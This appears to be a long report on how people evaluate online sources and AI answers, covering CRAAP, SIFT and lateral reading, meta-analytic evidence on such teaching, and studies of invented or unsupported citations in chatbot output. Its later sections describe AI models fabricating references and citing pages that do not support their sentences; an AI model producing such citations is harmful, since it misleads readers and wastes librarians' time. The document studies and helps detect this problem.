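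Defenders of checklists reply that the fault may lie in the teaching. Tardiff notes that students can look up an author's credentials elsewhere just as easily as they can read the biography on the page, if someone tells them to. Chico State's own explanation of CRAAP advises readers to look for other sources that confirm or dispute the information, and to research any organisation they don't know. Tardiff also mentions that courses built on Caulfield's moves needed at least two weeks of class time, which most librarians never get. Augustana College presents CRAAP to its students as a good way to start learning. *Fertilizing the Framework with CRAAP* (2026), a session at LOEX's conference on library teaching, defended it as a set of guiding questions.

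Tardiff's version of the list, CCOW, covers credentials, claims, objectives and worldview, with a task under each, such as searching for the author's name. "Worldview" is meant to make students notice how their own beliefs affect their judgement. Jaeger-McEnroe, in *Rethinking Authority and Bias*, keeps all five CRAAP criteria but treats them as considerations, not requirements. She revised the test after being invited to speak in a course on contemporary Indigenous issues, because the original questions about credentials and impartiality would have ruled out the kinds of source the students needed. She also criticises SIFT because looking for "better coverage" encourages people to rely on their existing idea of a good source, and because some communities may have no published coverage to find.

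Scholz-Crane's students were already asking the questions on a checklist but needed to know where to look for the answers, which weakens the claim that beginners need a list to learn what to ask. A checklist can still catch problems that a quick look at the publisher will miss. In the PayPal example, a search for "who is behind PayPal" would not reveal that the cited article was old, but the checklist's question about currency, meaning how recent a source is, would. Tardiff dropped currency from his list because it matters more for some topics than others, but leaving it out looks like a mistake for checking AI answers. Ziv and Bene advise using both methods in order: first leaving the page to decide whether it deserves attention, then reading it closely.

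### An answer about the minimum wage

Suppose someone asks an AI whether a higher minimum wage would hurt American restaurants. The AI replies that following Denmark's example would raise food prices and cut jobs, and cites the article on minimumwage.com.

A student using the CRAAP test would notice one real problem, the article's date of October 2014. Otherwise the article does well, since it is relevant and links to the New York Times and the Columbia Journalism Review. On the "About" page, the student would learn that the publisher is a nonprofit sponsoring "nonpartisan research" by economists at major universities. The student might reasonably decide to look for a newer article on the same site.

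A lateral reader would search for the Employment Policies Institute and learn within a few minutes that a public relations firm for restaurants created it. The restaurant owners may well be right, but the citation isn't enough to settle the question. The reader could then try to find better coverage, preferably a review of many studies by economists with no stake in the result. To trace the claim, the reader would open the newspaper stories that the article links to and check whether they support its argument.

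A reader who checks one source this way learns little about the rest of the answer. The next sentence may come from a different page, or from the model's training rather than any page. If the reader concludes that minimumwage.com is a poor source, they have reason to distrust that citation and perhaps to check the others more carefully.

### Good prose and false claims

Some checklist questions are about how a text is written, such as whether it has spelling mistakes or an emotional tone. These questions were always doubtful, and Jaeger-McEnroe removes them because they mostly penalise people who write in nonstandard English or describe their own experience. Careless writing in a person's text could at least hint at careless research. But a language model writes false sentences as smoothly as true ones, so good grammar, a calm tone and tidy headings don't help the reader tell which are true.

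In *Traditional Information Literacy Instruction Prepares Students to Evaluate AI Texts*, Laflen (2026) shows how hard it can be to spot false references by reading only the AI's answer. She asked Google's Gemini for a paper, with real sources, arguing that buildings should have no stairs. Gemini produced a clear thesis, neat sections and a reply to the objection that stairs are good exercise. It listed three references to well-known organisations, but only one, a World Health Organization report on disability, existed as written, and that report does not call for eliminating stairs. The only hint of a problem in the text was that the references were shortened. Newer models may invent fewer references, but Laflen expects them to continue to misrepresent real ones, and close reading of the answer won't reveal those errors either.

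A single paragraph can also mix true and false claims. In an example from Kalamazoo College's *AI Toolkit*, someone asked ChatGPT for an essay on Jim Henson's undergraduate studies at Ohio State University. Henson, who created the Muppets, went to the University of Maryland. ChatGPT accepted the mistake and correctly wrote that he took part in puppetry on campus, but placed him at Ohio State. It also credited his development to a drama professor, Dr. Richard Lederer. A quick search found no trace of Lederer at either university. A reader who confirmed that Henson was a student puppeteer would still have to check the claim about the professor.

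### What library guides advise

The usual advice in library guides is to read laterally, with one change. Kalamazoo College replaces the question "who's behind this information?" with "who can confirm this information?", because an AI answer has no author to look up. Students follow five steps:

1. Split the answer into specific claims that they can search for.
2. Look for support for one claim outside the AI tool.
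3. Ask what the prompt assumed and what the AI assumed.
4. Decide what is true, what is misleading and what is false.
5. Repeat for the next claim.

The third step is a useful addition because it could catch the asker's mistake about Henson's university. Brandeis University's *Generative AI and Critical Evaluation* and the University of Geneva's *Assess GenAI output using "lateral reading"* contain nearly the same procedure. Geneva credits its version to the University of Maryland's libraries, and the other two versions are worded so similarly that they probably come from there too. Their agreement therefore adds little support for the method.

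Brandeis also recommends a second round of lateral reading to find what an answer leaves out, which checking its claims one by one would not reveal. Students list the groups with an interest in the subject, then look for sources that represent the missing views. When Brandeis librarians asked ChatGPT and Bing for a short history of 16th-century art, the replies covered only European art, even when the librarians asked in Chinese or Arabic.

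Some of the Brandeis advice is out of date. In 2023, Bing gave word-for-word identical sentences with different footnotes, so the text could not have come from the sources in the footnotes. Students who follow the guide's advice to treat AI text as if it had no sources miss useful information when a search-assisted answer cites pages whose publishers they could investigate.

Laflen argues against the idea in her title, which sounds like an endorsement of the old methods. She uses "traditional" instruction to mean vertical reading and the habit of sending students only to scholarly sources. She recommends lateral reading instead, so she largely agrees with the library guides.

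Laflen tried the method in a technical writing course. Each student asked ChatGPT to define a term related to electronic waste, then compared the result with three to five other definitions. Most of ChatGPT's definitions were accurate. One student found that its definition of "end of use" better fitted "end of life", although both terms were new to her. It is encouraging that she caught the error, but this is a classroom anecdote, and Laflen did not compare her students with others who read the definitions without checking them.

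The guides have less on how long this checking takes. Lateral reading saved the fact-checkers time because one judgement about a publisher covered everything on its site. A reader who has to confirm each claim separately doesn't save that time. At two minutes a claim, an answer with 15 claims would take half an hour to check. Few people will do that for an everyday question, so Caulfield's advice to stop and decide how much one needs to know matters more. It makes sense to check the claims one intends to act on and leave the rest unverified.

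### Checklists made for AI

Some libraries recommend the ROBOT test, which stands for reliability, objective, bias, owner and type. AI.LD's *The ROBOT Test* (2024), a catalogue entry from a course on AI, dates it to March 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. Sandy Hervieux and Amanda Wheatley of McGill University created it to help people reading about AI applications judge whether the technology is legitimate, according to their description on a University of Missouri–St. Louis library guide.

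ROBOT is better suited to evaluating an AI tool than to checking its answers, although the College for Creative Studies' *ROBOT Critical AI Framework* presents it as a quick way to evaluate any AI-generated response. In the version that the University of Toronto reproduces, students ask who owns the technology, who can use it and which subtype of AI it is. They could answer all of these questions correctly for ChatGPT and still not know whether the claim about Denmark is true. The University of Western Australia's *Artificial Intelligence* more sensibly uses ROBOT for thinking about a tool and other tests, including CRAAP, for its output.

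ROBOT may still help someone choose an AI tool. Using it to judge answers would need separate evidence, and research on older checklists offers little support. Ziv and Bene reviewed the research and found courses in lateral reading that had improved students' judgement of online sources, but no comparable success for CRAAP or similar lists. A fair trial of ROBOT would give people AI answers with known errors and count how many errors they caught with and without the list.

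## How well the teaching works

Teaching people to judge sources helps modestly, and the gains vary widely between courses. People also pick up searching more readily than judging what they find. Much of the evidence comes from *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025), which pooled the results of 64 studies with 17,120 participants. Each study compared a group that was taught to judge sources with a group that was not.

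The studies covered lateral reading and three other approaches. In sourcing, students ask who made a document, when and for what purpose. In historical thinking, they also consider the circumstances in which it was written and compare it with other documents, as historians do. Multiple document literacy means understanding several texts, which may conflict, and combining their content.

### What an effect size of 0.42 means

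Fendt and colleagues give each result as an effect size, g, which is the taught group's average score minus the comparison group's, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread). The average g across all the studies was 0.42. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, this means a person in the middle of the taught group scores higher than about 66% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the teaching had no effect.

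For lateral reading, the average effect size was 0.55, which means the median taught person did better than about 71% of the untaught. That is a respectable gain, since half of all the courses in the meta-analysis lasted 90 minutes or less. But the two groups still overlap heavily. In a random pair with one person from each group, the untaught person would do better about 35% of the time. An effect size also doesn't show whether anyone became good at the task, because a group can improve a lot from a very low start.

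Results also vary widely around the average. Fendt and colleagues calculated a 95% prediction interval of −0.33 to 1.17, the range in which they would expect the effect in another study of this kind to fall 95% of the time. At the top of that range, the median taught person scores higher than 88% of the untaught group, and at the bottom, higher than only 37%. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one in seven would be negative, meaning the taught group did worse. The margin of error around the average is much narrower, from 0.35 to 0.49, but a school estimating what its own course will achieve needs the wider range.

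Little is yet known about why some courses work better than others. Fendt and colleagues tested many possible factors, including the students' education, the setting and the use of technology. Chance differences between samples could not explain 87% of the variation in results, and this fell only to 85% after they allowed for every factor that seemed to matter. Some of the most striking averages come from very few results. For instance, the effect of 0.94 for courses with fewer than five students per teacher is an average of three results.

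### Better searching, slightly better judging

| What the studies taught or measured | Average effect (g) | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Approach taught** | | |
| Lateral reading | 0.55 | −0.34 to 1.44 |
| Historical thinking | 0.42 | 0.01 to 0.82 |
| Sourcing | 0.41 | −0.30 to 1.11 |
| Multiple document literacy | 0.35 | −0.47 to 1.16 |
| **Outcome measured** | | |
| Knowledge about sources | 0.52 | −0.27 to 1.31 |
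| Search behaviour | 0.51 | −0.42 to 1.43 |
| Reasoning about credibility | 0.42 | −0.36 to 1.19 |
| Judgement of credibility | 0.29 | −0.28 to 0.87 |

The last row matters most to someone deciding whether to believe a text, and it has the smallest effect. An effect of 0.29 means that the median taught person judges credibility better than about 61% of the untaught group. Tests of judgement typically ask people to rate several sources, some credible and some not, while a test of search behaviour may only ask whether they looked for evidence in the right way. Fendt and colleagues' analysis found a smaller effect on judgement than on each of the other three outcomes, although they write in their discussion that the teaching improved all four to a comparable degree.

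The evidence that lateral reading works better than the other approaches is also weaker than Fendt and colleagues' summary suggests. When they compared it with the other three combined, the p-value was 0.093, which means that if there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about nine times in a hundred. Psychologists usually require fewer than five, but Fendt and colleagues had set their threshold at ten. When they compared lateral reading with each approach separately, only multiple document literacy did significantly worse, and again only by the looser threshold.

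They also tested each factor separately, so if studies of lateral reading more often measured search behaviour, where gains are larger, that could explain some of lateral reading's lead. Historical thinking has the only prediction interval in the table that lies entirely above zero, but it is based on only seven studies.

Practice on the real web may also help. Studies that let people search the open internet during the course had an average effect of 0.55, compared with 0.38 for those that used no digital technology. Only eight of the 64 studies allowed open searching, and the difference was again significant only at the 10% level.

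### Missing failures

A meta-analysis overstates an effect if researchers tend to publish their successes but not their failures. Fendt and colleagues ran several checks for this publication bias and concluded that it is unlikely in their field, although one of the checks suggests that the bias is present.

The check, called a z-curve, starts from the statistically significant results, those that chance alone would seldom produce. It uses their strength to estimate what share of all the tests researchers ran, reported or not, were significant. Bartoš and Schimmack (2022) describe the method in *Z-curve 2.0* and call this share the expected discovery rate. If the share of significant results among the reported tests is much higher, many unsuccessful tests are probably missing. In the meta-analysis, 51% of the reported results were significant, but the expected discovery rate was 16%. The margins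 of error, 45% to 57% and 6% to 32%, do not overlap.

The gap can also be expressed as a count of missing tests. Fendt and colleagues collected 246 results, about 125 of them significant. If those 125 were 16% of all the tests researchers had run, there would have been about 780 tests, with more than 500 missing. If the expected rate were 32%, the top of its margin, about 145 would still be missing. *Z-Curve Plot* (2025) proposes both the expected discovery rate and a count of missing studies as measures of publication bias, so this is a normal way to read the figures. Fendt and colleagues describe the expected discovery rate as the proportion of true positive results, which is a different quantity. This may be why the gap did not worry them.

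Most of their other checks test whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, and these showed no such pattern. Bartoš and Schimmack warn that such checks often miss bias and cannot be trusted when effects vary widely, as they do here. Another check lowered the average effect from 0.42 to 0.36.

The z-curve's estimate of the expected discovery rate is imprecise for a collection of this size. In Bartoš and Schimmack's simulations with 100 studies, estimates typically missed the true rate by about 12 percentage points. Many of the 246 results also come from the same studies, so the real margins of error are probably wider than the reported ones. Still, these weaknesses seem unlikely to explain all of the 35-point gap.

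This is still far better than in social psychology, where Bartoš and Schimmack found similar expected rates of 14% and 16% even though about 90% of published results were significant. Researchers who study source evaluation at least report many of their failures. The z-curve also suggests that 69% of the significant results would be significant again in an exact repeat, though Bartoš and Schimmack caution that this estimate tends to be optimistic. The teaching most likely works, but by somewhat less than the published average.

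### Six lessons in a school district

*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of lateral reading under ordinary school conditions. Over three months, 271 students in an urban district's required government course had six lessons on evaluating online sources, while 228 students in other classes followed the regular course. The researchers trained the teachers, who then gave the lessons.

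In the third lesson, the teacher first evaluates two sources vertically, using only what is on the page, and then the students search for each one. The first source is the website of the Against Malaria Foundation, which looks a little dubious because it has a ".com" address, a plain design and prominent requests for money. A search shows that it is a well-respected charity. The second is a tweet by Joseph Mercola, a physician with more than 280,000 followers. A search shows that he sells dietary supplements and that American regulators have warned him several times about illegal health claims. The pair is well chosen because students who saw only sources like Mercola might learn to distrust everything.

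Wineburg and colleagues had first tried the lessons with 441 students in another district. They learned mainly to teach fewer strategies more thoroughly, so they gave more of the time to lateral reading.

Before and after the lessons, students took tests with the same questions about different material. For example, they had to spot the conflict of interest in an article sponsored by a bank and evaluate a climate change website funded by fossil fuel companies. Students who had the lessons improved significantly more than the others. Andrews (2022) reports in the Stanford news article *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* that their scores doubled but were still only half of the possible points.

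Andrews calls the study a randomised experiment. Wineburg and colleagues describe a matched comparison with a "cluster-randomized" analysis, so it isn't clear to what extent the classes that got the lessons were chosen at random. If teachers or schools helped choose them, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### A college course and a Canadian programme

A team that included Caulfield has also tested his material (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021, *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*). The students learned four moves that closely resemble SIFT, with "circle back" (start again if the search gets stuck) in place of "stop". They were first-years at an American public university with open admission, and almost half were the first in their family to go to college. Four instructors each taught the moves in at least one class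 and the usual civics course in at least one other, which gave 136 taught students and 94 controls.

The taught students had three class sessions on the moves, three more to practise them on material about immigration, and three online assignments. Before and after the teaching, everyone evaluated four items, such as a photograph of supposedly mutated flowers near the Fukushima nuclear plant or a clinic's article on treating cancer with baking soda. Students rated how much they trusted each item and explained why. An explanation scored 0 if the student made no effort, 1 if it only discussed the item itself, and 4 if the student had looked elsewhere and reached a correct conclusion.

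At the start, 7% of all students scored a 4 on at least one item, and afterwards 61% of the taught students did. On average, the taught students scored a 4 on about one item in four, while the controls almost never did. Taught students did best on news stories that might be fake, where 44% scored a 4. They did worst on material from campaign groups, such as a mining association's video about coal, where 14% scored a 4. Any level of trust except the two extremes counted as correct for that material, so most of the others probably lost marks because they never checked other sources.

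The gap between the groups may overstate the course's effect, because Brodsky and colleagues scored what students wrote, not what they did in the browser. A student who searched but didn't mention it would have scored low, and the course had given the taught students the words to describe their searching. The instructor also mattered. One instructor's students had about four times the odds of scoring a 4 as another's, even though all the instructors had the same slides and script and met regularly to go over the lessons.

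A larger programme in Canada, CTRL-F, taught lateral reading to 2,278 middle and high school students. In *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues compared 316 of them with 287 students who had the same teachers but not the programme. Before the lessons, students said they preferred some lateral reading strategies but rarely used them. Afterwards, the students in the programme used them more than the others, and their behaviour matched their stated preferences more closely.

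### Where taught students still go wrong

Students most often fail by staying on the page instead of searching elsewhere. In the American college trial, 39% of the taught students never managed to both search elsewhere and reach the right conclusion. Those who attempted more of the online assignments did better, perhaps because practice helped or because diligent students do well on tests. Prior knowledge of the media did not predict which students succeeded at least once.

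Students are also poor judges of their own habits. Before the course, they reported using lateral reading between "sometimes" and "often", but almost none used it in the test. Among the students who were taught, those who later succeeded at least once had reported using it no more than those who never succeeded. A library that surveys its students about checking sources will therefore learn little about whether they actually do it.

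Other students leave the page and still get the answer wrong, as Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) found in *Lateral reading: College students learn to critically evaluate internet sources in an online course*. They added four one-hour modules to an online nutrition course, with videos, exercises and recordings of an expert checking the same sources. One test question asked whether a website was a trustworthy source on global warming. The site rejected the scientific consensus, and a search would reveal its fossil fuel funding. Students were told they could open a new tab and search.

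Before the modules, 3 of the 87 students consulted another site. Afterwards 67 did, and 36 of them raised sound doubts about the website. The other 31 either decided that the site was credible or rejected it for an irrelevant reason. Judged by the quality of their reasoning, 41% of the class succeeded, whereas counting only searches would have put the figure at 77%.

Many students dropped bad habits after the modules. The number who trusted the site for its ".org" address fell from 23 to 7, and the number who trusted it for having links or citations fell from 21 to 7. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from taking a similar test twice, though practice alone is unlikely to have raised the class's result from 3 to 67. The lessons were about nutrition and the test was about social and political topics, which suggests that students had learned more than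 a few facts about particular websites.

Some of the wrong conclusions probably come from poor searches, like that of the historian who typed the name of minimumwage.com as separate words. In *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025), the quality of the results depended on which part of a news article inspired the search, and people's weak first searches improved when they used the whole page of results to rephrase them. Brief training had little effect on how people searched. This is a gap in the teaching, because other experiments have found that a bad search can strengthen belief in a false story.

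Students may also finish a lesson knowing a lot about one lobby group but little about how to check the next one. Researchers have started to study lessons with such problems in mind. *Discussing Credibility and Corroboration* (2026) examines how students reason about sources and claims while they learn lateral reading. *Conversations After Lateral Reading* examines whether discussions in six high school classes focused on the example or on skills that students could use again. Its subtitle calls for supporting teachers to "focus on process, not content".

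### A national trial in Germany

Most people who need to judge a source are not taking a required course that teaches them how. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) tested two kinds of training on 2,666 adults representative of the German population. Some learned lateral reading to tell trustworthy news outlets from untrustworthy ones, and others learned to search for a specific claim to see whether it was credible. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the trainings or to none, which makes this a stronger design than most of the classroom studies.

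The main measure was discernment, meaning how much more a person trusts reliable material than unreliable material. Both kinds of training improved it slightly, though some of the gains were too small to tell apart from zero. On average, lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy sources, while searching for claims raised trust in trustworthy ones. People in both groups also searched for more information, and there was no sign that the training backfired.

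Two weeks later, the trial no longer detected a difference between the trained groups and the control group. Discernment had improved in all the groups, including the one with no training, so this does not necessarily mean that people forgot what they had learned. The first test may have made people think about sources, or they may have got better at the test by taking it again. The trained groups may have kept everything they learned while the control group caught up.

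Other evidence on how long the gains last is more hopeful but no more conclusive. Berger, Kerkhof and colleagues (2023), in *Debunking "Fake News" on Social Media*, found that a brief media literacy lesson still helped after two weeks. In Canada, 994 of the CTRL-F students took a later test and had kept their gains. But they were fewer than half of the students in the programme, and apparently no untaught group took the later test. The lack of an untaught group is a serious weakness given the German result, because untaught students might have improved too. In the American college trial, students took the final test within a few weeks of the last lesson, and Brodsky and colleagues say that how long the gains last still needs study.

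### Why classrooms show larger gains

The meta-analysis only partly supports the obvious explanation, which is the amount of teaching. The school district's students had six lessons over three months, and few adults in a survey would sit through that. But courses that lasted several weeks had an average effect of 0.46, while watching a video or reading a prompt had an effect of 0.37, and the analysis could not distinguish the two. Fendt and colleagues suggest that very short lessons look good partly because researchers often test people straight afterwards. For lateral reading, more time seemed to help. Each extra 100 minutes went with an increase of about 0.10 in the effect.

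Practice may matter more than the length of the training. In the classroom trials, students tried the method repeatedly on new examples, and a teacher could step in when they got stuck. They also had to attend and usually got credit for the work, whereas an adult at home can ignore the lesson as soon as the survey ends. Adults who choose to take such training might also respond differently from those assigned to it by researchers. Stock, Hertwig and Kozyreva (2026) are studying this question with 7,000 people in Germany and the United States in *Self-Selection into Digital Literacy Interventions Against Misinformation*.

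What the studies measured probably explains much of the remaining difference in their results. Untaught students almost never leave the page, so scores on a test that rewards doing so start near zero and have a lot of room to rise. Adults rating news outlets already have years of experience with which ones to trust, so a lesson can add less. The German trial shows both patterns, as people searched more but their discernment improved only slightly. In the meta-analysis, too, judgement improved less than searching did. A school's count of students who now read laterally and a national survey's measure of discernment could therefore reflect much the same improvement.

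### From web pages to AI answers

None of these trials tested people on AI answers. The students evaluated websites, tweets, photographs, charts and videos, nearly all of which had an identifiable person or organisation behind them. Lateral reading suits such material because searching for the name is often enough to decide whether to trust the source. A paragraph from a chatbot has no such name to search for, so the reader has to check its claims one by one.

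The meta-analysis resembles this task even less than the trials do. Fendt and colleagues left out studies that taught people only to assess claims, because they were interested in how people judge sources. Their figure of 0.55 therefore applies best to someone who opens the pages an AI answer cites and asks who published them. It is weak evidence about whether the same person would notice a false sentence without a citation.

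The claim-searching half of the German trial is the nearest match to checking an AI answer, and its effect on discernment was small. The training was about specific claims that people knew they had to assess, whereas someone reading an AI answer has to pick out the claims that need checking from a page of fluent text, and nobody has told them that anything might be wrong. None of the trials asked people to open a cited page and see whether it supported a particular sentence, or to work out what an answer had left out.

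## Checking that a cited work exists and supports the claim

Checking a reference means finding out whether the work exists and whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Librarians have a good routine for confirming that a work exists, and it works on AI answers with little change. Checking for support requires reading the work, and AI answers fail this check much more often than the first.

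### How librarians verify a reference

A thorough check has five steps:

1. Search for the exact title, in quotation marks, in a subject database and in Google Scholar.
2. Look the work up in a library catalogue and follow its identifier. Most recent journal articles have a DOI, a permanent code that should lead to the article's own page.
3. See whether the details fit together. A journal's website usually lists its issues, so it is easy to find out whether that volume came out in that year and what is on those pages.
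4. Look for a retraction, which means that the journal has withdrawn the article. Publishers normally mark this on the article's page.
5. Find the passage that should support the claim, and read it.

Searching for the title is the quickest step, but it can mislead. Ojala (2026), in *Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem*, relays the advice to search Google Scholar for the exact title and warns that invented references appear there too. Google Scholar also lists works found only in other papers' references, so a result without a link to the work itself is weak evidence that the work exists.

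The identifier has to lead to the cited work itself. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, found a model that gave the exact title of a real heart study with the identifier of an orthodontics paper. In Information Matters' *AI Hallucinations in Academic Research*, the writer looked up the journal volume and issue given in a real-looking reference and found no such article. A retracted article passes the first three steps because it exists.

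A librarian can rarely prove that a work does not exist. Emilia Marcyk, head of reference at Michigan State University's libraries, said in an interview excerpted by the AI Incident Database that she can only say where she would expect to find a real article and that it isn't there. Such an absence is strong evidence that a journal article doesn't exist, because journals list what they publish, but it is weak evidence that an archived letter doesn't, because the letter may be in a box that nobody has described online.

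A reference with one wrong detail may still be real, because people make mistakes when citing real works. Ojala describes O. Uplavici, a supposed Czech author whose name was really the title of an 1887 paper, "About Dysentery". Nobody corrected the mistake until 1938. Invented references tend to have more errors. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes an analysis of 100 invented references in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference. Every one of those references had several wrong details.

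### Requests for works that do not exist

Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, has received requests for invented books since late 2022, according to 404 Media's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI Hallucinated Books*. The requests increased in summer 2025, after special editions of the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* carried an AI-written reading list that credited real authors with books they never wrote. Some people who asked for those books may never have used a chatbot.

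Ojala expected requests for non-existent articles to fall as people learned about the problem, but they kept coming. WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026) reports that they are increasing. Marcyk says that before ChatGPT she could be fairly sure that any reference someone sent her existed, even if it was hard to get hold of.

The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT generates 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. Some of these cite invented publications or archival documents. In Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, Sarah Falls, who runs the library's services for researchers, says the documents are harder to check because each would be the only copy. The library plans to ask researchers to vet their sources and disclose any that came from AI, and will probably limit the time its staff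 spend on verification.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which runs a large historical archive, has warned about chatbots that invent catalogue numbers and even whole archives. Its *Important notice* recommends the ICRC's online catalogue and published scholarship for finding genuine references. The notice also assures readers that a missing document does not mean the ICRC is hiding something, which suggests that some people have thought so.

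It is unclear how much staff time all this takes. *When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?* (Jinio and Lastimosa) analyses 19 comments that library workers posted on Reddit in April 2026, and concludes that reference work is shifting towards slow verification and repair. Nineteen comments are too few to measure staff time. *Call for Participation* (Edwards, 2025) advertised a survey of staff who handle article requests, which could provide better numbers.

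An article reposted on Seenthis reports that, by some estimates, research librarians waste up to 15% of their working hours on requests for non-existent records. This looks like the Library of Virginia's figure, which is a share of that one library's emailed questions, not of working hours. If so, a person or a program misread a real source, and searching for the title will not catch that kind of error.

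### How often models invent references

Models invent references most often when they cannot search the web. Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply it. In 55% of the 24,518 replies, the model named a paper that was not in any of four large indexes. The rate was 98% for the worst model, the very small Ministral 3B, and 35% for the five models released in 2026.

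Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10%, partly because it declined 52% of the requests. It invented 21% of the references it did supply. Some models now decline to answer, contrary to the ICRC's notice that AI tools always produce an answer, but only two of the 26 did so often. The test was also hard. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was a known fabrication, so there may have been no real paper that fitted.

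When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it nearly always got the journal and year right. It gave the correct list of authors only about half the time. When the list was wrong, the model had usually kept the first author and invented the others. A reader who finds the wrong co-authors should therefore try to correct the reference before dismissing it.

Web search reduces the problem considerably. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested links from ten search-assisted models and deep research agents, all now old. Between 5% and 18% of the links did not open, depending on the model. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages, and so probably never led anywhere. Google's deep research agent had the highest rate of such links and OpenAI's had one of the lowest, so long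 reports do not have to contain many fake links. The archive has gaps, so a few of the "fake" pages may once have existed.

Invented references also get into print. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, led by Topaz and published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers remained uncorrected.

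The true number may be much higher. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in four collections of papers and measured the rise since 2022 in the share that matched no known work. They estimate that these collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. For PubMed Central, the archive that the *Lancet* audit drew on, they estimate 8,140 in August 2025 alone, twice what the audit found in three years. The audit probably missed many because it counted only references that could be individually identified as fabricated. Zhao and colleagues attribute the whole rise in unmatched references to AI, so their estimate may include some ordinary errors.

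Peer review does not catch most invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints, papers posted before journal review, and found that 85% of the invented references were still in the published versions. One author told Retraction Watch that hers got in because AI tools added references to her drafts and she kept some to verify later, in case they were real but hard to find. So a reference in a published paper still needs checking. Even Zhao and colleagues counted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so they would miss an invented title with that many citations.

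### Three tests for a link

Most search-assisted answers link to the web pages they cite, so readers can click the link instead of searching for a title. They then need to check whether the link opens, whether the page is on the topic, and whether it supports the sentence. According to the International Accounting Bulletin, some links in several PwC Middle East reports led to pages that did not exist, and many others led to pages without the claimed evidence. One cited paper, on air quality in Riyadh, appears to have been invented.

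In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at PwC in the United States ran all three tests on reports by 14 models. They gave each model a web search tool and research questions that required combining several sources. A program then split each report into sentences, matched the sentences with their links and fetched the pages. Another model judged whether each page was on topic and whether it supported the sentence. A citation failed the last test if the page contradicted the sentence or lacked its facts, or if the judging model was uncertain.

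| Model | Link opens | Page on topic | Page supports sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex | 97% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 88% | 52% |
| Pixtral Large | 100% | 65% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
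| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 61% | 34% |
| OSS-120B | 84% | 69% | 24% |

GPT-5.4 shows the problem most clearly. Nearly all of its links opened and 94% of the pages were on the topic, but fewer than half supported the sentence that cited them. A reader who clicked on a few links and glanced at the pages would have thought the report was well sourced.

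The ranking of the models is less certain than the overall pattern. Onweller and colleagues describe a set of 130 questions, but each model's rate of producing a cited report is a multiple of one thirtieth, so each model may have answered only 30. Pixtral Large produced a cited report for 17% of questions, which would be five reports. All of these models now have successors.

The support scores may also be too low. When a link came at the end of a passage, the program also applied it to the uncited sentences before it, even if the link was a citation for only the last sentence. The program also tested each link separately, so if a sentence combined facts from two pages, both links could fail even though the pages together supported the sentence.

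In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo and colleagues judged 761,495 citations in shorter search-assisted answers and found a less severe problem. They put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, to ten models. Of the citations they could evaluate, 30.6% seriously misrepresented the page or had no basis in it, with rates ranging from 12% to 45% across models. Most citations were either fully supported or not supported at all. Their AI judge agreed well with human annotators, but they could retrieve only 58% of the distinct pages, and forums were especially likely to block them.

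*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites an earlier study with a similar result, in which about 30% of the statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support. It also cites a possible explanation. In one model that answered from retrieved documents, whether the model attached a citation could be separated from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A reader may therefore learn nothing from a tidy citation about where the statement came from.

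Newer models still overstate what papers contain. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gave six systems a set of papers and asked whether earlier research had already addressed a question. Independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 claims that a supplied paper was a near match. The systems were given the right papers, so better searching would not have helped.

### More searching, less support

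Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the models could search, from 2 tool calls to 150. A tool call is one use of an outside tool, such as a web search.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: page supports sentence | Claude Opus 4.6: page supports sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

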